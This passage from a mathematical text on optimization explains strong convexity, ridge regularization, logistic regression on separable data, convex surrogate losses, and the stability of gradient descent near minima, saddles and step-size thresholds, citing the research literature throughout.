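Strong convexity guarantees that a minimum exists. For any point w, every v with f(v) ≤ f(w) lies within 2‖∇f(w)‖/μ of w, because further out the quadratic term in the strong convexity inequality outweighs any decrease from the linear term. A minimum over this closed, bounded ball is therefore a minimum over the whole space, and Weierstrass's theorem guarantees that the ball contains one. Strong convexity implies strict convexity, so the minimum is also unique. In *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, Garrigos and Gower (2023) state existence and uniqueness for every continuous strongly convex function on the whole space, whether or not it is differentiable.

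The gradient at any point now bounds the distance to the solution w*. Writing the inequality once from w to w* and once from w* to w, and adding the two, gives

μ‖w − w*‖² ≤ ∇f(w)·(w − w*).

The right side is at most ‖∇f(w)‖·‖w − w*‖, so

‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇f(w)‖/μ.

Wang (2019), in *CSE 203B*, gives the bound with 2/μ in place of 1/μ, which is what the existence argument yields directly. For the error in value, we minimise the right side of the strong convexity inequality over v. The lowest point of the bowl is at v = w − ∇f(w)/μ, and it follows that

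f(w) − f(w*) ≤ ‖∇f(w)‖²/(2μ).

With a strong convexity constant μ = 0.1 and a gradient of length 0.001, the current point is within 0.01 of the solution, and the objective there is within 0.000005 of its minimum. If we know μ, Boyd and Vandenberghe's warning that local methods provide no information about suboptimality does not apply here. The lecture notes *Strong Convexity* point out that when the objective is smooth but not strongly convex, the gradient's length does not bound the distance to a solution. For example, the slope of eˣ at −20 is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, but eˣ has no minimum.

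The same bound limits how far the solution moves when the problem changes slightly. If we add a linear term p·w to the objective f, the gradient of f at the new minimum equals −p, so the new minimum lies within ‖p‖/μ of the old one. Similarly, in learning from data, if the objective averages the losses on n examples and no single example's gradient is longer than G, replacing one example changes the gradient by at most 2G/n and therefore moves the solution by at most 2G/(nμ).

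*Tilt stability, uniform quadratic growth, and strong metric regularity of the subdifferential* (2012) studies a local version of this property. A local minimum is tilt-stable if, for all small enough tilts, the tilted function has exactly one minimiser in some fixed ball around the original minimum, and this minimiser moves by at most a constant times the change in tilt. For functions with continuous second derivatives, the tilt-stable minima are exactly the non-degenerate ones. The minimum of x⁴ is strict but not tilt-stable, because the distance it moves divided by the size of the tilt grows without limit as the tilt shrinks.

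Strong convexity also makes gradient descent fast. Suppose that no eigenvalue of the Hessian exceeds L anywhere, and take a step size η of at most 1/L. The upper limit on curvature keeps a step from overshooting badly, and each step lowers the objective by at least (η/2)‖∇f(w_t)‖². By the bound on the error in value, ‖∇f(w_t)‖² is at least 2μ(f(w_t) − f(w*)). Putting the two together gives

f(w_{t+1}) − f(w*) ≤ (1 − ημ)(f(w_t) − f(w*)).

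Each step removes at least a fraction ημ of the remaining error, or μ/L at the largest of these step sizes. Garrigos and Gower prove that the squared distance to the solution shrinks at least as fast. Without assuming strong convexity, they prove that the error for a convex objective with a minimum is at most ‖w₀ − w*‖²/(2ηt) after t steps. Making that bound a thousand times smaller takes a thousand times as many steps, whereas under strong convexity a fixed number of extra steps is enough.

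The ratio L/μ thus measures how hard the problem is for gradient descent. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (Weissmann, 2026) illustrates the two constants by drawing x², whose second derivative is 2, between a parabola of curvature 1 below and one of curvature 10 above. Both bounds are valid but loose, and loose constants make the guarantee more pessimistic than necessary.

### Two identical features

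Suppose that a table of data contains the same measurement in two columns, and that a linear model gives each column its own weight. For a single example with measurement 1 and target 2, the squared error is

f(w) = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)².

Like (x + y)² in the previous section, this function has a line of global minima, w₁ + w₂ = 2. The Hessian has eigenvalue 2 in the direction (1, 1) and 0 in the direction (1, −1), so the function is convex but not strongly convex. Garrigos and Gower's general rule is that a least-squares objective is strongly convex exactly when different weights always produce different predictions on the data, and here the weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) produce the same prediction.

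The point that gradient descent converges to depends on where it starts. The two components of the gradient are equal, so the difference w₁ − w₂ never changes. From (0, 0) the method converges to (1, 1), and from (3, 0) it converges to (2.5, −0.5).

A ridge penalty adds a multiple of the squared length of the weight vector:

f(w) + (0.1/2)‖w‖².

Setting the gradient to zero gives w₁ = w₂ = 2/2.1, so the only solution is about (0.952, 0.952). The penalty raises both eigenvalues by 0.1, to L = 2.1 and μ = 0.1, which gives a ratio L/μ of 21. With η = 1/2.1, each step multiplies the error in the objective value by at most 20/21, so 142 steps are enough to reduce it a thousandfold.

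The guarantee allows for more steps than this problem needs. Here the first step removes all the error along (1, 1), and each step multiplies the distance along (1, −1) by 20/21. The error in value depends on the square of that distance, so 71 steps are always enough. From (0, 0), which has no error along (1, −1), one step reaches the solution exactly.

The penalty also changes the answer. At (0.952, 0.952) the model predicts 1.905 instead of 2. A weaker penalty brings the prediction closer to the target but gives up some of the benefits of strong convexity:

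| Penalty strength μ | Each weight | L/μ | Steps guaranteed to suffice | Largest move under a tilt of length 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 3 | 18 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 21 | 142 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 201 | 1,386 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 2,001 | 13,819 | 10 |

The last column is the bound ‖p‖/μ, which a tilt along (1, −1) attains. Without a penalty, the same tilt leaves the problem with no solution, because the tilted objective decreases without bound along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2.

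As the penalty shrinks, the solution approaches (1, 1), the point on the line of minima nearest the origin. Unpenalised gradient descent from (0, 0) also reaches this point, and does so faster. Garrigos and Gower note that for least squares, the bound on the error in value holds with the smallest non-zero eigenvalue in place of μ. Here that eigenvalue is 2, the same as L, so a step size of ½ reaches the line in one step from anywhere. The penalty gives a single, stable answer but requires extra steps and introduces a small bias.

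### Convex problems without a minimum

Logistic regression is a standard way to fit a linear classifier. Each example i has a vector of features x_i and a label y_i, which is 1 or −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of w·x_i. The objective is the average over the examples of

log(1 + exp(−y_i w·x_i)).

This loss is small when w·x_i has the correct sign and is far from zero. The objective is convex, but whether it has a minimum depends on the data.

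The data are linearly separable if some weight vector u classifies every example correctly. Scaling u up then brings every example's loss closer to zero, but no finite weights reach zero. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, show that the total loss has no critical point, because the dot product of u with the gradient is a sum of negative terms, one for each example, so the gradient is never zero. The theorem about strict local minima still holds, but this problem has no such minimum to apply it to.

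Separable data are common when there are many features. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, study logistic regression with normally distributed features as the numbers of examples and features grow in a fixed ratio. They find a sharp threshold in the number of features per example, above which the probability that the problem has a solution goes to zero. The threshold depends on how strongly the features predict the labels.

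Gradient descent still behaves predictably on separable data. As the number of steps t increases, the length of w grows like log t and the loss falls like 1/t. For a single example with feature 1 and label 1, a weight that starts at 0 and is trained with step size 1 reaches about 6.9 after a thousand steps and 13.8 after a million.

The length has no effect on the predictions, which depend only on the direction of w. Soudry and colleagues prove that the direction converges to that of the maximum-margin separator, the solution of another convex problem:

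minimise ‖w‖² subject to y_i w·x_i ≥ 1 for every example.

This separator keeps the nearest examples as far as possible from the boundary between the classes. It appears because the loss has an exponential tail. As w grows, the examples nearest the boundary still have the largest losses, and their share of the gradient approaches 100%, however many other examples there are. The steps then add up to a combination of those nearest examples, as the optimality conditions for the maximum-margin problem require.

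The maximum-margin problem has a strongly convex objective, so it has exactly one solution. Gradient descent on a problem without a minimum thus leads, slowly, to the strict minimum of a different problem. For almost all datasets, the error in direction after t steps shrinks like 1/log t, so halving it requires roughly squaring the number of steps. The result is also specific to the algorithm, and Soudry and colleagues warn that adaptive methods such as Adam, which rescale each coordinate's steps, can lead in another direction.

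A ridge penalty of any strength restores a unique minimum. Soudry and colleagues cite work by Rosset and colleagues showing that, as the penalty shrinks to zero, the direction of the penalised solution approaches the same maximum-margin separator.

### A unique minimum that gradient descent can miss

When the data are not separable and the features span the whole space, the logistic objective is strictly convex and has exactly one minimum, at finite weights. Gradient descent converges to this minimum from any starting point if its constant step size is below 2/L, where L is the largest curvature anywhere. Close to the minimum, only the local curvature λ matters, and step sizes up to 2/λ are stable, for reasons given in the next section.

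These limits can differ widely because the logistic loss is most curved at w = 0 and flatter elsewhere. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (Meng, Orvieto and colleagues, 2024) considers n − 1 identical examples of length 1 and one more with the opposite label. For n = 100, L is 0.25 and λ is 0.0099, so the first limit is 8 and the second is about 202.

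Meng and colleagues prove that with one feature, gradient descent converges to the minimum from every starting point for step sizes up to 1/λ. For every step size between 1/λ and 2/λ, they can construct a dataset on which gradient descent, from some starting points, settles into a repeating cycle and never approaches the minimum. With two or more features, they can construct such a dataset even when the step size is an arbitrarily small fraction of 2/λ.

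One of the paper's examples starts with 250 copies of the feature value 1 and 200 copies of −1, all labelled 1. With step size 1.5/λ, gradient descent converges. After adding 15 copies of the value 70 and recomputing λ, gradient descent from the same starting point repeats a cycle of seven points. The added copies have almost no gradient while w is positive, because the classifier gets them right by a wide margin. When a step takes w below zero, the classifier gets them all badly wrong, and their combined gradient sends w back to where the cycle began. The minimum is still stable, so gradient descent would still converge from a start close enough to it.

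These constructions depend on a few enormous outliers, and the authors saw no clear cycles below 2/λ on two real datasets with scaled features. This suggested that giving all examples the same length might cure the problem. Meng, Goujaud and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression*, prove that with one feature it does, and that even a fourfold spread in lengths is harmless. With two features it does not. Their counterexample, which they found with the help of AI tools, has 809 examples of length 1, all with label 1:

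- 800 copies of (1, 0)
- 1 copy of (−1, 0)
- 4 copies of (0.28, 0.96)
- 4 copies of (0.28, −0.96)

At a step size of about 1.88/λ, some starting points lead to a cycle between two mirror-image points. The two slanted groups alternately pull the weights up and down. No example is unusually large, but the dataset is extremely lopsided. If the features are spread evenly over the sphere and the objective averages over that whole distribution, convergence has been proved for every step size below 2/λ. Whether this also holds for finite samples from that distribution is still open.

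A ridge penalty does not fully solve the problem either. Meng and colleagues report that, on separable data with a ridge penalty, a 2025 result by Wu and colleagues guarantees convergence for only some of the step sizes below the local limit. All these failures come from steps that are too large. A small enough step size always finds the minimum, though it may take far longer.

### When the objective is a substitute

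Finding the unique minimum may still not give us what we wanted if the objective is a convex substitute for something else, as the spam filter's hinge loss is. For an example with features x and label y, this loss is max(0, 1 − y w·x).

Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, describe a dataset with one feature on which this goes badly wrong. Here is a version with definite numbers:

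| Share of examples | Feature x | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.05 | 1 |
| 45% | −0.05 | −1 |
| 5% | −1 | 1 |
| 5% | 1 | −1 |

A classifier that predicts the sign of wx with any positive w is right about the first two groups and wrong about the others, so its error rate is 10%. The average hinge loss is

0.9·max(0, 1 − 0.05w) + 0.1·max(0, 1 + w).

Between w = −1 and w = 20, the slope of the loss is −0.045 + 0.1 = 0.055, so the loss falls as w decreases. Below −1, the second term is zero and the slope is −0.045. The minimum is therefore at w = −1, and it is strict, unique and sharp. Yet the classifier at this minimum gets 90% of the examples wrong, because the loss changes little with how it classifies the many examples near zero but rises a lot when it misclassifies the few far from zero.

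Ben-David and colleagues show that this problem can arise with any convex loss, not just the hinge loss. For any such loss and any positive error rate, however small, there are data on which some linear classifier achieves that rate while the minimiser of the loss misclassifies almost all of the data.

The guarantee improves if some good classifier also keeps most examples away from its boundary. Suppose the feature vectors have length at most 1, and some w of length at most B satisfies y w·x ≥ 1 for all but a fraction ν of the examples. The minimiser of the hinge loss then has an error rate of at most (B + 1)ν. With B = 20 and ν = 0.001, that is 2.1%. In general, no convex loss can guarantee a bound less than half as large, so the hinge loss is within a factor of two of the best by this measure. The dataset above has B = 20 and ν = 0.1, so its bound exceeds 100%.

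The theory is more reassuring when classifiers need not be linear. A loss is consistent if driving its average towards the lowest value any function can achieve also drives the error rate towards its lowest possible value. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) restates a classical theorem about losses that depend only on the product of the label and the prediction: a convex loss of this kind is consistent exactly when it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope there. The hinge and logistic losses both meet this condition. But the theorem applies to a much richer family of classifiers than the linear ones, and the training problem for that family is usually no longer convex in the parameters. The theorem also describes only what happens as the average loss approaches its lowest value, so *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) looks for bounds on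 how much classification error can remain when the loss is only nearly minimised.

Consistency can fail for harder goals such as adversarially robust classification, where an example counts as an error if some small change to its features would make the classifier wrong. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives the condition a loss φ must meet to be consistent for this goal on all data. When both labels are equally likely, some prediction α must achieve an average loss, ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α), below φ(0). If φ is convex, that average is at least φ(0) for every α, so no convex loss meets this condition. However, the known counterexample used a single, atypical distribution, and a convex loss may still be consistent on other data.

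## Stable and unstable equilibria of gradient descent

Strictness compares the objective's values near a point and is a separate property from stability, which concerns whether a method that starts nearby stays nearby. The equilibria of gradient flow, dw/dt = −∇f(w), are the points where the gradient is zero, so they are the critical points of f, including minima, maxima and saddles. An equilibrium w* is stable if, for every distance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that every trajectory starting within δ of w* stays within ε of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, every trajectory that starts close enough converges to w*.

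### Why a strict minimum is stable

By the chain rule, the objective changes along a trajectory at the rate

df/dt = ∇f(w)·dw/dt = −‖∇f(w)‖².

The objective f therefore decreases whenever the point moves. A function that never increases along trajectories and has a strict minimum at the equilibrium is called a Lyapunov function. Finding one proves that the equilibrium is stable, so there is no need to solve the equations of motion. At a strict local minimum of f, f itself is a Lyapunov function.

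For small enough ε, f is greater than f(w*) everywhere else in the closed ball of radius ε around w*, because w* is a strict local minimum. On the surface of the ball, the lowest value of f is therefore f(w*) + m for some m > 0. By continuity, f is below f(w*) + m at every point within some smaller distance δ of w*. A trajectory that starts there cannot reach the surface, because f never increases along a trajectory.

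A trajectory that stays close to a strict local minimum may not converge to it. The function x⁴(2 + cos(1/x)) from the table of failed converses has a strict minimum at 0 and other local minima arbitrarily close to it, and a trajectory that starts at one of those never moves. Even an isolated local minimum may not attract nearby trajectories. The integral in the same table has only one minimum, but its derivative is also zero at other points arbitrarily close to that minimum, and gradient flow stops at the first one it meets.

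The missing condition is that w* is an isolated critical point. The trajectory then stays in a small ball where w* is the only critical point. Rauch proves that any point a trajectory approaches again and again must be critical, so the trajectory converges to w*. Conversely, if there are other critical points arbitrarily close to w*, trajectories that start at them never move. If w* is not a local minimum, there are lower points arbitrarily close to it, and a trajectory that starts at one cannot rise back to w*. So under gradient flow, an equilibrium is asymptotically stable exactly when it is a local minimum and an isolated critical point.

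The Lyapunov argument also gives an estimate of the basin of attraction. For any level α above f(w*), Rauch shows that the connected piece of the region f ≤ α containing w* lies entirely in the basin if it is closed and bounded and contains no other critical point. For the worse well of the tilted double well, at x = 0.960, any α between the minimum value and the barrier height of 1.011 satisfies these conditions. As α approaches the barrier height, the piece grows to fill the interval from 0.075 to 1.335. This estimate is exact on the left but much too small on the right, where the true basin is unbounded.

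### When minima and stable points come apart

The proof used strictness, and without it a local minimum can be unstable. Absil and Kurdyka construct an example with derivatives of every order:

f(x, y) = e^(−1/y²)(y² + 1 + sin(1/y²)) / (1 + x²),

with f = 0 on the x-axis. The function is never negative, so the origin is a local minimum, though not a strict one. As y approaches zero, the graph has infinitely many valleys running parallel to the x-axis. Dividing by 1 + x² makes every valley floor slope gently downwards as x moves away from zero.

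For any trajectory that starts at a small positive x and y, there is a height y₁ between the starting height and the x-axis at which the slope in the y direction is zero for every x. The trajectory cannot cross the line y = y₁, so it never reaches the axis. Instead, x grows without limit. Since such starting points lie arbitrarily close to the origin, the origin is unstable.

This escape is very slow. From (0.1, 0.2), gradient flow needs more than 10¹¹ units of time to bring x to 1, because the factor e^(−1/y²) is about 10⁻¹¹ at y = 0.2. The example disproves the general claim that minima are stable, but nobody is likely to notice the effect in a computation.

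A stable equilibrium need not be a local minimum, even in one variable. The function e^(−1/x²) sin(1/x), set to 0 at 0, takes negative values arbitrarily close to 0, so 0 is not a local minimum. However, the function also has local maxima arbitrarily close to 0 on both sides. A trajectory that starts between two of them stays between them, so 0 is stable.

Both functions are smooth but not analytic at the origin. Absil and Kurdyka prove that if the objective is analytic near an equilibrium, the equilibrium is stable if and only if it is a local minimum, and asymptotically stable if and only if it is a strict local minimum.

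| Critical point | Smooth objective | Analytic objective |
|---|---|---|
| local minimum and isolated critical point | asymptotically stable | asymptotically stable |
| strict local minimum | stable, may not attract | asymptotically stable |
| local minimum | may be unstable | stable |
| not a local minimum | may be stable | unstable |

Peano's polynomial (y − x²)(y − 3x²) falls in the last row, so the origin is unstable even though it is a local minimum along every straight line through it.

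### Łojasiewicz's bound on path length

In the unstable example, a trajectory can start at a value as close to zero as we like and still travel infinitely far. The proof for analytic functions excludes this by bounding the length of the path. It rests on an inequality that Stanisław Łojasiewicz proved in the 1960s. If f is analytic near w*, there are constants c > 0 and ρ, with 0 ≤ ρ < 1, such that

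‖∇f(w)‖ ≥ c|f(w) − f(w*)|^ρ

for every w close enough to w*. The slope can become small near w*, but only at a limited rate compared with the height.

Suppose that w* is a local minimum with f(w*) = 0, and let s be the distance travelled along a trajectory. Gradient flow moves in the direction of steepest descent, so df/ds = −‖∇f‖ ≤ −cf^ρ. As long as f is positive, it follows that

d(f^(1−ρ))/ds = (1 − ρ)f^(−ρ)·df/ds ≤ −c(1 − ρ).

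The quantity f^(1−ρ) thus falls by at least c(1 − ρ) for each unit of distance. It cannot go below zero, so a trajectory that starts at w₀ has length at most

f(w₀)^(1−ρ) / (c(1 − ρ)).

This bound shrinks to zero as w₀ approaches w*. A trajectory that starts close enough to w* is therefore too short to leave the neighbourhood where the inequality holds, so w* is stable.

The Mexican hat f = (x² + y² − 1)² illustrates the bound for minima that are not strict. At distance r from the origin, the gradient has length 4r√f, so outside the unit circle the inequality holds with c = 4 and ρ = ½. At r = 1.1, f = 0.0441 and the bound on path length is 0.105. The actual path runs straight in to the circle and has length 0.1. The path may end at a different minimum near the one we had in mind.

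The inequality fails for e^(−1/x²), whose slope at height f is 2f(ln(1/f))^(3/2). For every c > 0 and every ρ < 1, this slope is smaller than cf^ρ close enough to zero.

The remaining parts of the theorem also follow from the inequality. Where the gradient is zero, the right side must be zero too, so every critical point near w* has the same value as w*. If w* is a strict local minimum, no other point near it has that value, so w* is an isolated critical point and therefore asymptotically stable. If w* is not a local minimum, a trajectory can start at a nearby point with a lower value. If this trajectory stayed near w*, it would have to approach critical points with value f(w*). It must therefore leave, because f starts below f(w*) and never increases along the trajectory.

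The exponent ρ also controls the speed of gradient descent. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) shows that the distance to the limit shrinks geometrically if ρ is at most ½. If ρ is larger, the distance after t steps is at most a constant times t^(−(1−ρ)/(2ρ−1)). The exponent is ½ for x² and ¾ for x⁴. For x⁴ the distance is therefore of order 1/√t, so each further correct decimal place takes about a hundred times as many steps.

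### Kinks and finite steps

Many machine learning objectives have kinks, where the gradient is undefined. The subgradient method replaces the gradient with a subgradient, which at a kink can be any average of the nearby gradients. The method may not converge, even on |x|. With a fixed step size of 0.1 and a start at 0.03, it alternates between −0.07 and 0.03 forever.

Josz and Lai (2022), in *Lyapunov stability of the subgradient method with constant step size*, call a point stable if starting close enough to it and taking small enough steps keeps the method as close to it as we like. They study semi-algebraic functions (those whose graphs can be described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities) whose slope is bounded near every point. For these functions, they prove that every stable point is a local minimum and every strict local minimum is stable.

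Their result does not cover non-strict minima, which can behave differently in discrete and continuous time. Take f(x, y) = |xy − 1|, whose minima fill the curve xy = 1. Away from the curve, a step of size η changes (x, y) to (x − ηy, y − ηx) or (x + ηy, y + ηx), depending on the side, and both multiply x² − y² by 1 − η². At the minimum (2, ½) this quantity is 3.75. A run that starts nearby keeps jumping across the curve. Unless a step lands exactly on it, x² − y² shrinks towards zero and the run drifts along the curve to the neighbourhood of (1, 1). With η = 0.01, x² − y² halves about every 6,900 steps. With steps ten times smaller, the drift takes a hundred times as many steps but still happens, so (2, ½) is unstable. Gradient flow leaves x² − y² unchanged and stops at the curve, so (2, ½) is stable in continuous time. *Sufficient conditions for instability of the subgradient method with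 constant step size* (2022) looks for general conditions under which such minima are unstable.

The point (1, 1) is not a strict minimum of f either, but it is stable by a criterion that Josz (2025) proves in *Lyapunov stability of the Euler method*. The criterion uses a second continuous function g that small discrete steps never increase near the point. Under mild conditions on f, a strict local minimum of f + g is stable, even when the step size varies. Josz builds such functions from quantities that the continuous flow conserves. Here g = |x² − y²| works, because f + g is zero only at (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

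On smooth objectives, gradient descent with small steps behaves much like gradient flow. Josz and Ouyang (2025), in *Reachability of gradient dynamics*, consider a broad class of objectives that includes the smooth semi-algebraic ones, and assume that no Hessian eigenvalue exceeds L in absolute value. They show that every local minimum is stable if the step sizes stay below some constant smaller than 2/L and have an infinite sum. If the steps stay below some constant smaller than 1/L, then arbitrarily close to any critical point that is not a local maximum, there are starting points other than the point itself from which gradient descent converges to it. Small steps therefore do not rule out any local minimum, however poor or sharply curved, or any saddle. Criscitiello and Rebjock (2024), in *Gradient flows and the Łojasiewicz inequality, with an application to higher-order criticality*,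 prove that every saddle of an analytic function is the limit of some gradient flow trajectory. The important question about saddles is therefore how many starting points lead to them.

### Why random starts miss strict saddles

Near a critical point with Hessian H, a small displacement p obeys dp/dt ≈ −Hp. Its component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ therefore changes like e^(−λt), so it shrinks if λ is positive and grows if λ is negative. At the barrier of the untilted double well, λ = −4, so a displacement of 10⁻⁶ grows to about 0.1 in 2.9 units of time. A single negative eigenvalue makes an equilibrium unstable, so every strict saddle is unstable, including every maximum with negative curvature.

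Lee and colleagues illustrate the effect on gradient descent with

f(x, y) = x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2,

which has minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1) and a strict saddle at the origin. A step of size η changes x to (1 − η)x and y to (1 + η)y − ηy³. On the x-axis y stays at zero, so with η below 1 the method converges to the saddle. Just off the axis y grows by a factor of nearly 1 + η per step, and the method leaves.

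With finite steps, some starting points off the axis also lead to the saddle, contrary to their conclusion that only points on the axis do. With η = 0.1, every point with y = √11 ≈ 3.317 lands on the axis after one step, and points on infinitely many other horizontal lines reach it after more steps. All these lines together still have zero area, so a starting point drawn from, say, a normal distribution has zero probability of lying on any of them.

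The general theorem assumes that f has continuous second derivatives, that no Hessian eigenvalue exceeds L in size anywhere, and that η is below 1/L. A randomly started run then has zero probability of converging to any given strict saddle. By the centre-stable manifold theorem, the points near the saddle from which gradient descent stays nearby forever lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, so this surface has zero volume. A run that converges to the saddle must reach the surface after some number of steps. Because η is below 1/L, each step has a smooth inverse, which maps sets of zero volume to sets of zero volume. The starting points that reach the surface after any given number of steps therefore have zero volume. There are only countably many possible numbers of steps, so the set of all starting points that lead to the saddle also has zero volume.

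Lee and colleagues extended this to countably many strict saddles, and in 2017 Panageas and Piliouras removed the countability restriction. If every critical point is either a local minimum or a strict saddle, then gradient descent from a random starting point, if it converges, almost surely converges to a local minimum. The theorem does not guarantee convergence or distinguish better local minima from worse ones.

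If the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue at a critical point, gradient descent from a random start can have a positive probability of converging there, even when the point is not a minimum. The origin of x³ is an example. The second derivative is zero there, and gradient descent with small steps converges to it from every small positive start, so a random start between −1 and 1 has a substantial chance of ending there.

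The condition on the step size matters too. Musat and Boumal (2025), in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, describe a smooth function that equals (x² − y²)/2 within distance 1 of the origin and (x² + y²)/2 beyond distance 2. With η = 1, gradient descent started anywhere beyond distance 2 reaches the saddle at the origin in one step. But they prove that for almost every step size, however large, gradient descent avoids the strict saddles of any function with continuous second derivatives. It can fail to do so only if a step maps a region of positive volume to a set of zero volume, which can happen only where the determinant of I − ηH(w) is zero. At each fixed w this determinant is a polynomial in η that equals 1 at η = 0, so only finitely many step sizes make it zero. Averaging over all points and step sizes shows that, for almost every η, the set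 of points where the determinant is zero has zero volume.

Programs often choose the step size as they go. A backtracking line search tries a large step size, then shrinks it by a fixed factor until the objective falls by enough. A tiny change in the current point can change the accepted step size, so the proof above no longer applies. Musat and Boumal start the search from the last accepted step size, instead of the original large one, once the gradient is shorter than some threshold. If the run converges, its step size eventually becomes constant, and for almost every initial step size the method avoids strict saddles.

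For step sizes that shrink to zero on a schedule, a proof by Panageas and colleagues covered only isolated saddles. *A non-autonomous center-stable set theorem for saddle avoidance in optimization* (Muşat and Boumal, 2026) removes that restriction by using a sequence of surfaces, one for each step, instead of a single one. *Randomized coordinate gradient descent almost surely escapes strict saddle points* (2025) extends the saddle-avoidance result to a method that updates one randomly chosen coordinate at a time.

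Such theorems can complete a proof of convergence to a global minimum when the landscape is simple enough. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) shows that the relevant critical points are all strict saddles, except for two solutions that differ only in the order of the neurons. Because gradient descent avoids strict saddles, it converges to one of the two solutions from almost every starting point.

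### How long escape can take

Gradient descent can stay near a saddle for a very long time even if it has zero probability of converging to it. On x₁² − x₂² with η = ¼, each step halves x₁ and multiplies x₂ by 1.5. Starting from x₂ = 10⁻⁶, it takes 35 steps for x₂ to exceed 1. Starting from 10⁻¹², it takes 69. The delay grows only logarithmically as the initial displacement shrinks, so one saddle is not much of an obstacle.

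A series of saddles delays the method much longer than a single one. Suppose that x₃ halves at every step while x₂ is growing, and that the method must leave the next saddle along x₃. After T steps at the first saddle, x₃ has shrunk by a factor of 2^T, and it needs about 1.71T steps to recover if it grows by a factor of 1.5 per step. If each wait is 1.71 times the one before, a first wait of 10 steps leads to a wait of more than 1,200 steps at the tenth saddle and more than 250,000 at the twentieth.

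Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) formalize this mechanism in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*. They construct a smooth function of d variables on which gradient descent passes d saddles before it reaches one of 2^d equally good minima. With a starting point drawn uniformly from the cube [−1, 1]^d and a step size of at most 1/L, gradient descent is, with probability one, still at least a fixed distance from every minimum after a number of steps exponential in d. Zuo (2020), in *Notes on Worst-case Inefficiency of Gradient Descent Even in R^2*, argues that exponential delays can occur with only two variables.

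Random noise can help gradient descent escape saddle points faster. In *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017) analyse a version of gradient descent that perturbs the current point, moving it to a random point in a small ball around it, when the gradient is small and there has been no recent perturbation. The points in the ball from which gradient descent would remain stuck form a thin band, so a random point is unlikely to fall in it. In the example above, a perturbation that sets x₂ to 10⁻³ leads to escape in 18 steps, no matter how close to zero x₂ was before. On the function that Du and colleagues constructed, the perturbed method reaches a minimum in polynomial time with probability close to one.

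Jin and colleagues also assume that the Hessian does not change too abruptly. Their method then finds an approximate second-order point, which passes Hazan's test, in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε² and (log d)⁴. In the 2015 guarantee by Ge and colleagues for noisy gradient descent, the number of steps grew at least as fast as d⁴, and in 2016 Levy reduced this to d³ for a variant that normalises the gradient. For a million parameters, d³ is 10¹⁸ and (ln d)⁴ is about 36,000, although the constants also matter. When each gradient is a noisy estimate from a sample of the data, the bound in *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) grows like 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε². Noise of this kind does not solve the problem of x³, because the origin passes the second-order test exactly.

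### The 2/η threshold

Finite steps can also make a minimum unstable. Near a non-degenerate minimum with Hessian H, the displacement p after one step of gradient descent is approximately

(I − ηH)p.

To first order, each gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the minimum along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. The displacement shrinks if λ is strictly between 0 and 2/η. Every eigenvalue must meet this condition, so the minimum is linearly stable if the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is below 2/η and unstable if it is above.

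Both minima of the untilted double well have curvature 8, which gives a threshold of η = 0.25. Near the minimum at 1, gradient descent behaves as follows:

| Step size η | Factor 1 − 8η | Motion near x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6 | approaches from one side |
| 0.125 | 0 | approaches fastest |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | approaches, jumping from side to side |
| 0.25 | −1 | approaches very slowly, jumping from side to side |
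| 0.26 | −1.08 | moves away, then alternates between 0.887 and 1.084 |

At a step size of exactly 0.25, the linear approximation doesn't determine whether gradient descent converges, but in this case the higher-order terms make it do so. At 0.26, the same terms keep the iterates in the well, but without convergence, and the objective alternates between about 0.045 and 0.030.

In the tilted double well with c = 0.3, the global minimum has curvature 8.87 and the worse minimum has curvature 7.06, so their step-size thresholds are about 0.225 and 0.283. For any step size between these, the global minimum is unstable and the worse one is stable. Stability at a given step size depends only on the curvature at the minimum, not on how low the minimum is. The curvature, in turn, depends on the units of x. Substituting x = 10u raises the worse minimum's curvature to 706 and lowers its threshold to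 about 0.0028.

A minimum with zero curvature can attract nearby starts at any step size. On x⁴, gradient descent with step size η multiplies x by 1 − 4ηx² at each step, so it converges to 0 from every start with |x| < 1/√(2η).

The argument that rules out strict saddles also applies to minima with sharpness λ above 2/η. Musat and Boumal state it for any point where a step multiplies some small displacement by a factor greater than 1 in absolute value, and at these minima the factor is 1 − ηλ < −1. For almost every step size, the set of starting points from which gradient descent converges to such a minimum has zero volume. Josz and Ouyang connect this to neural networks, where researchers have found that sharpness tends to level off near 2/η during training with large steps.

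The threshold applies only near a minimum, and a run with large steps may behave erratically long before it gets there. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) studies the problem of writing a given number or matrix as a product. For a single number, the paper derives the exact critical step size for convergence. At that step size, arbitrarily small changes to the starting point can send the method to a saddle or to global minima with arbitrarily large parameters.

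## Problems with many strict local minima of different quality

Avoiding strict saddles does not guarantee a good solution, because a non-convex problem can have so many local minima that an optimization run almost never reaches the best one.

### Adding up double wells

Take the tilted double well with c = 0.3 and add up n copies, one for each coordinate:

F(x) = f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ), with f(x) = (x² − 1)² + 0.3x.

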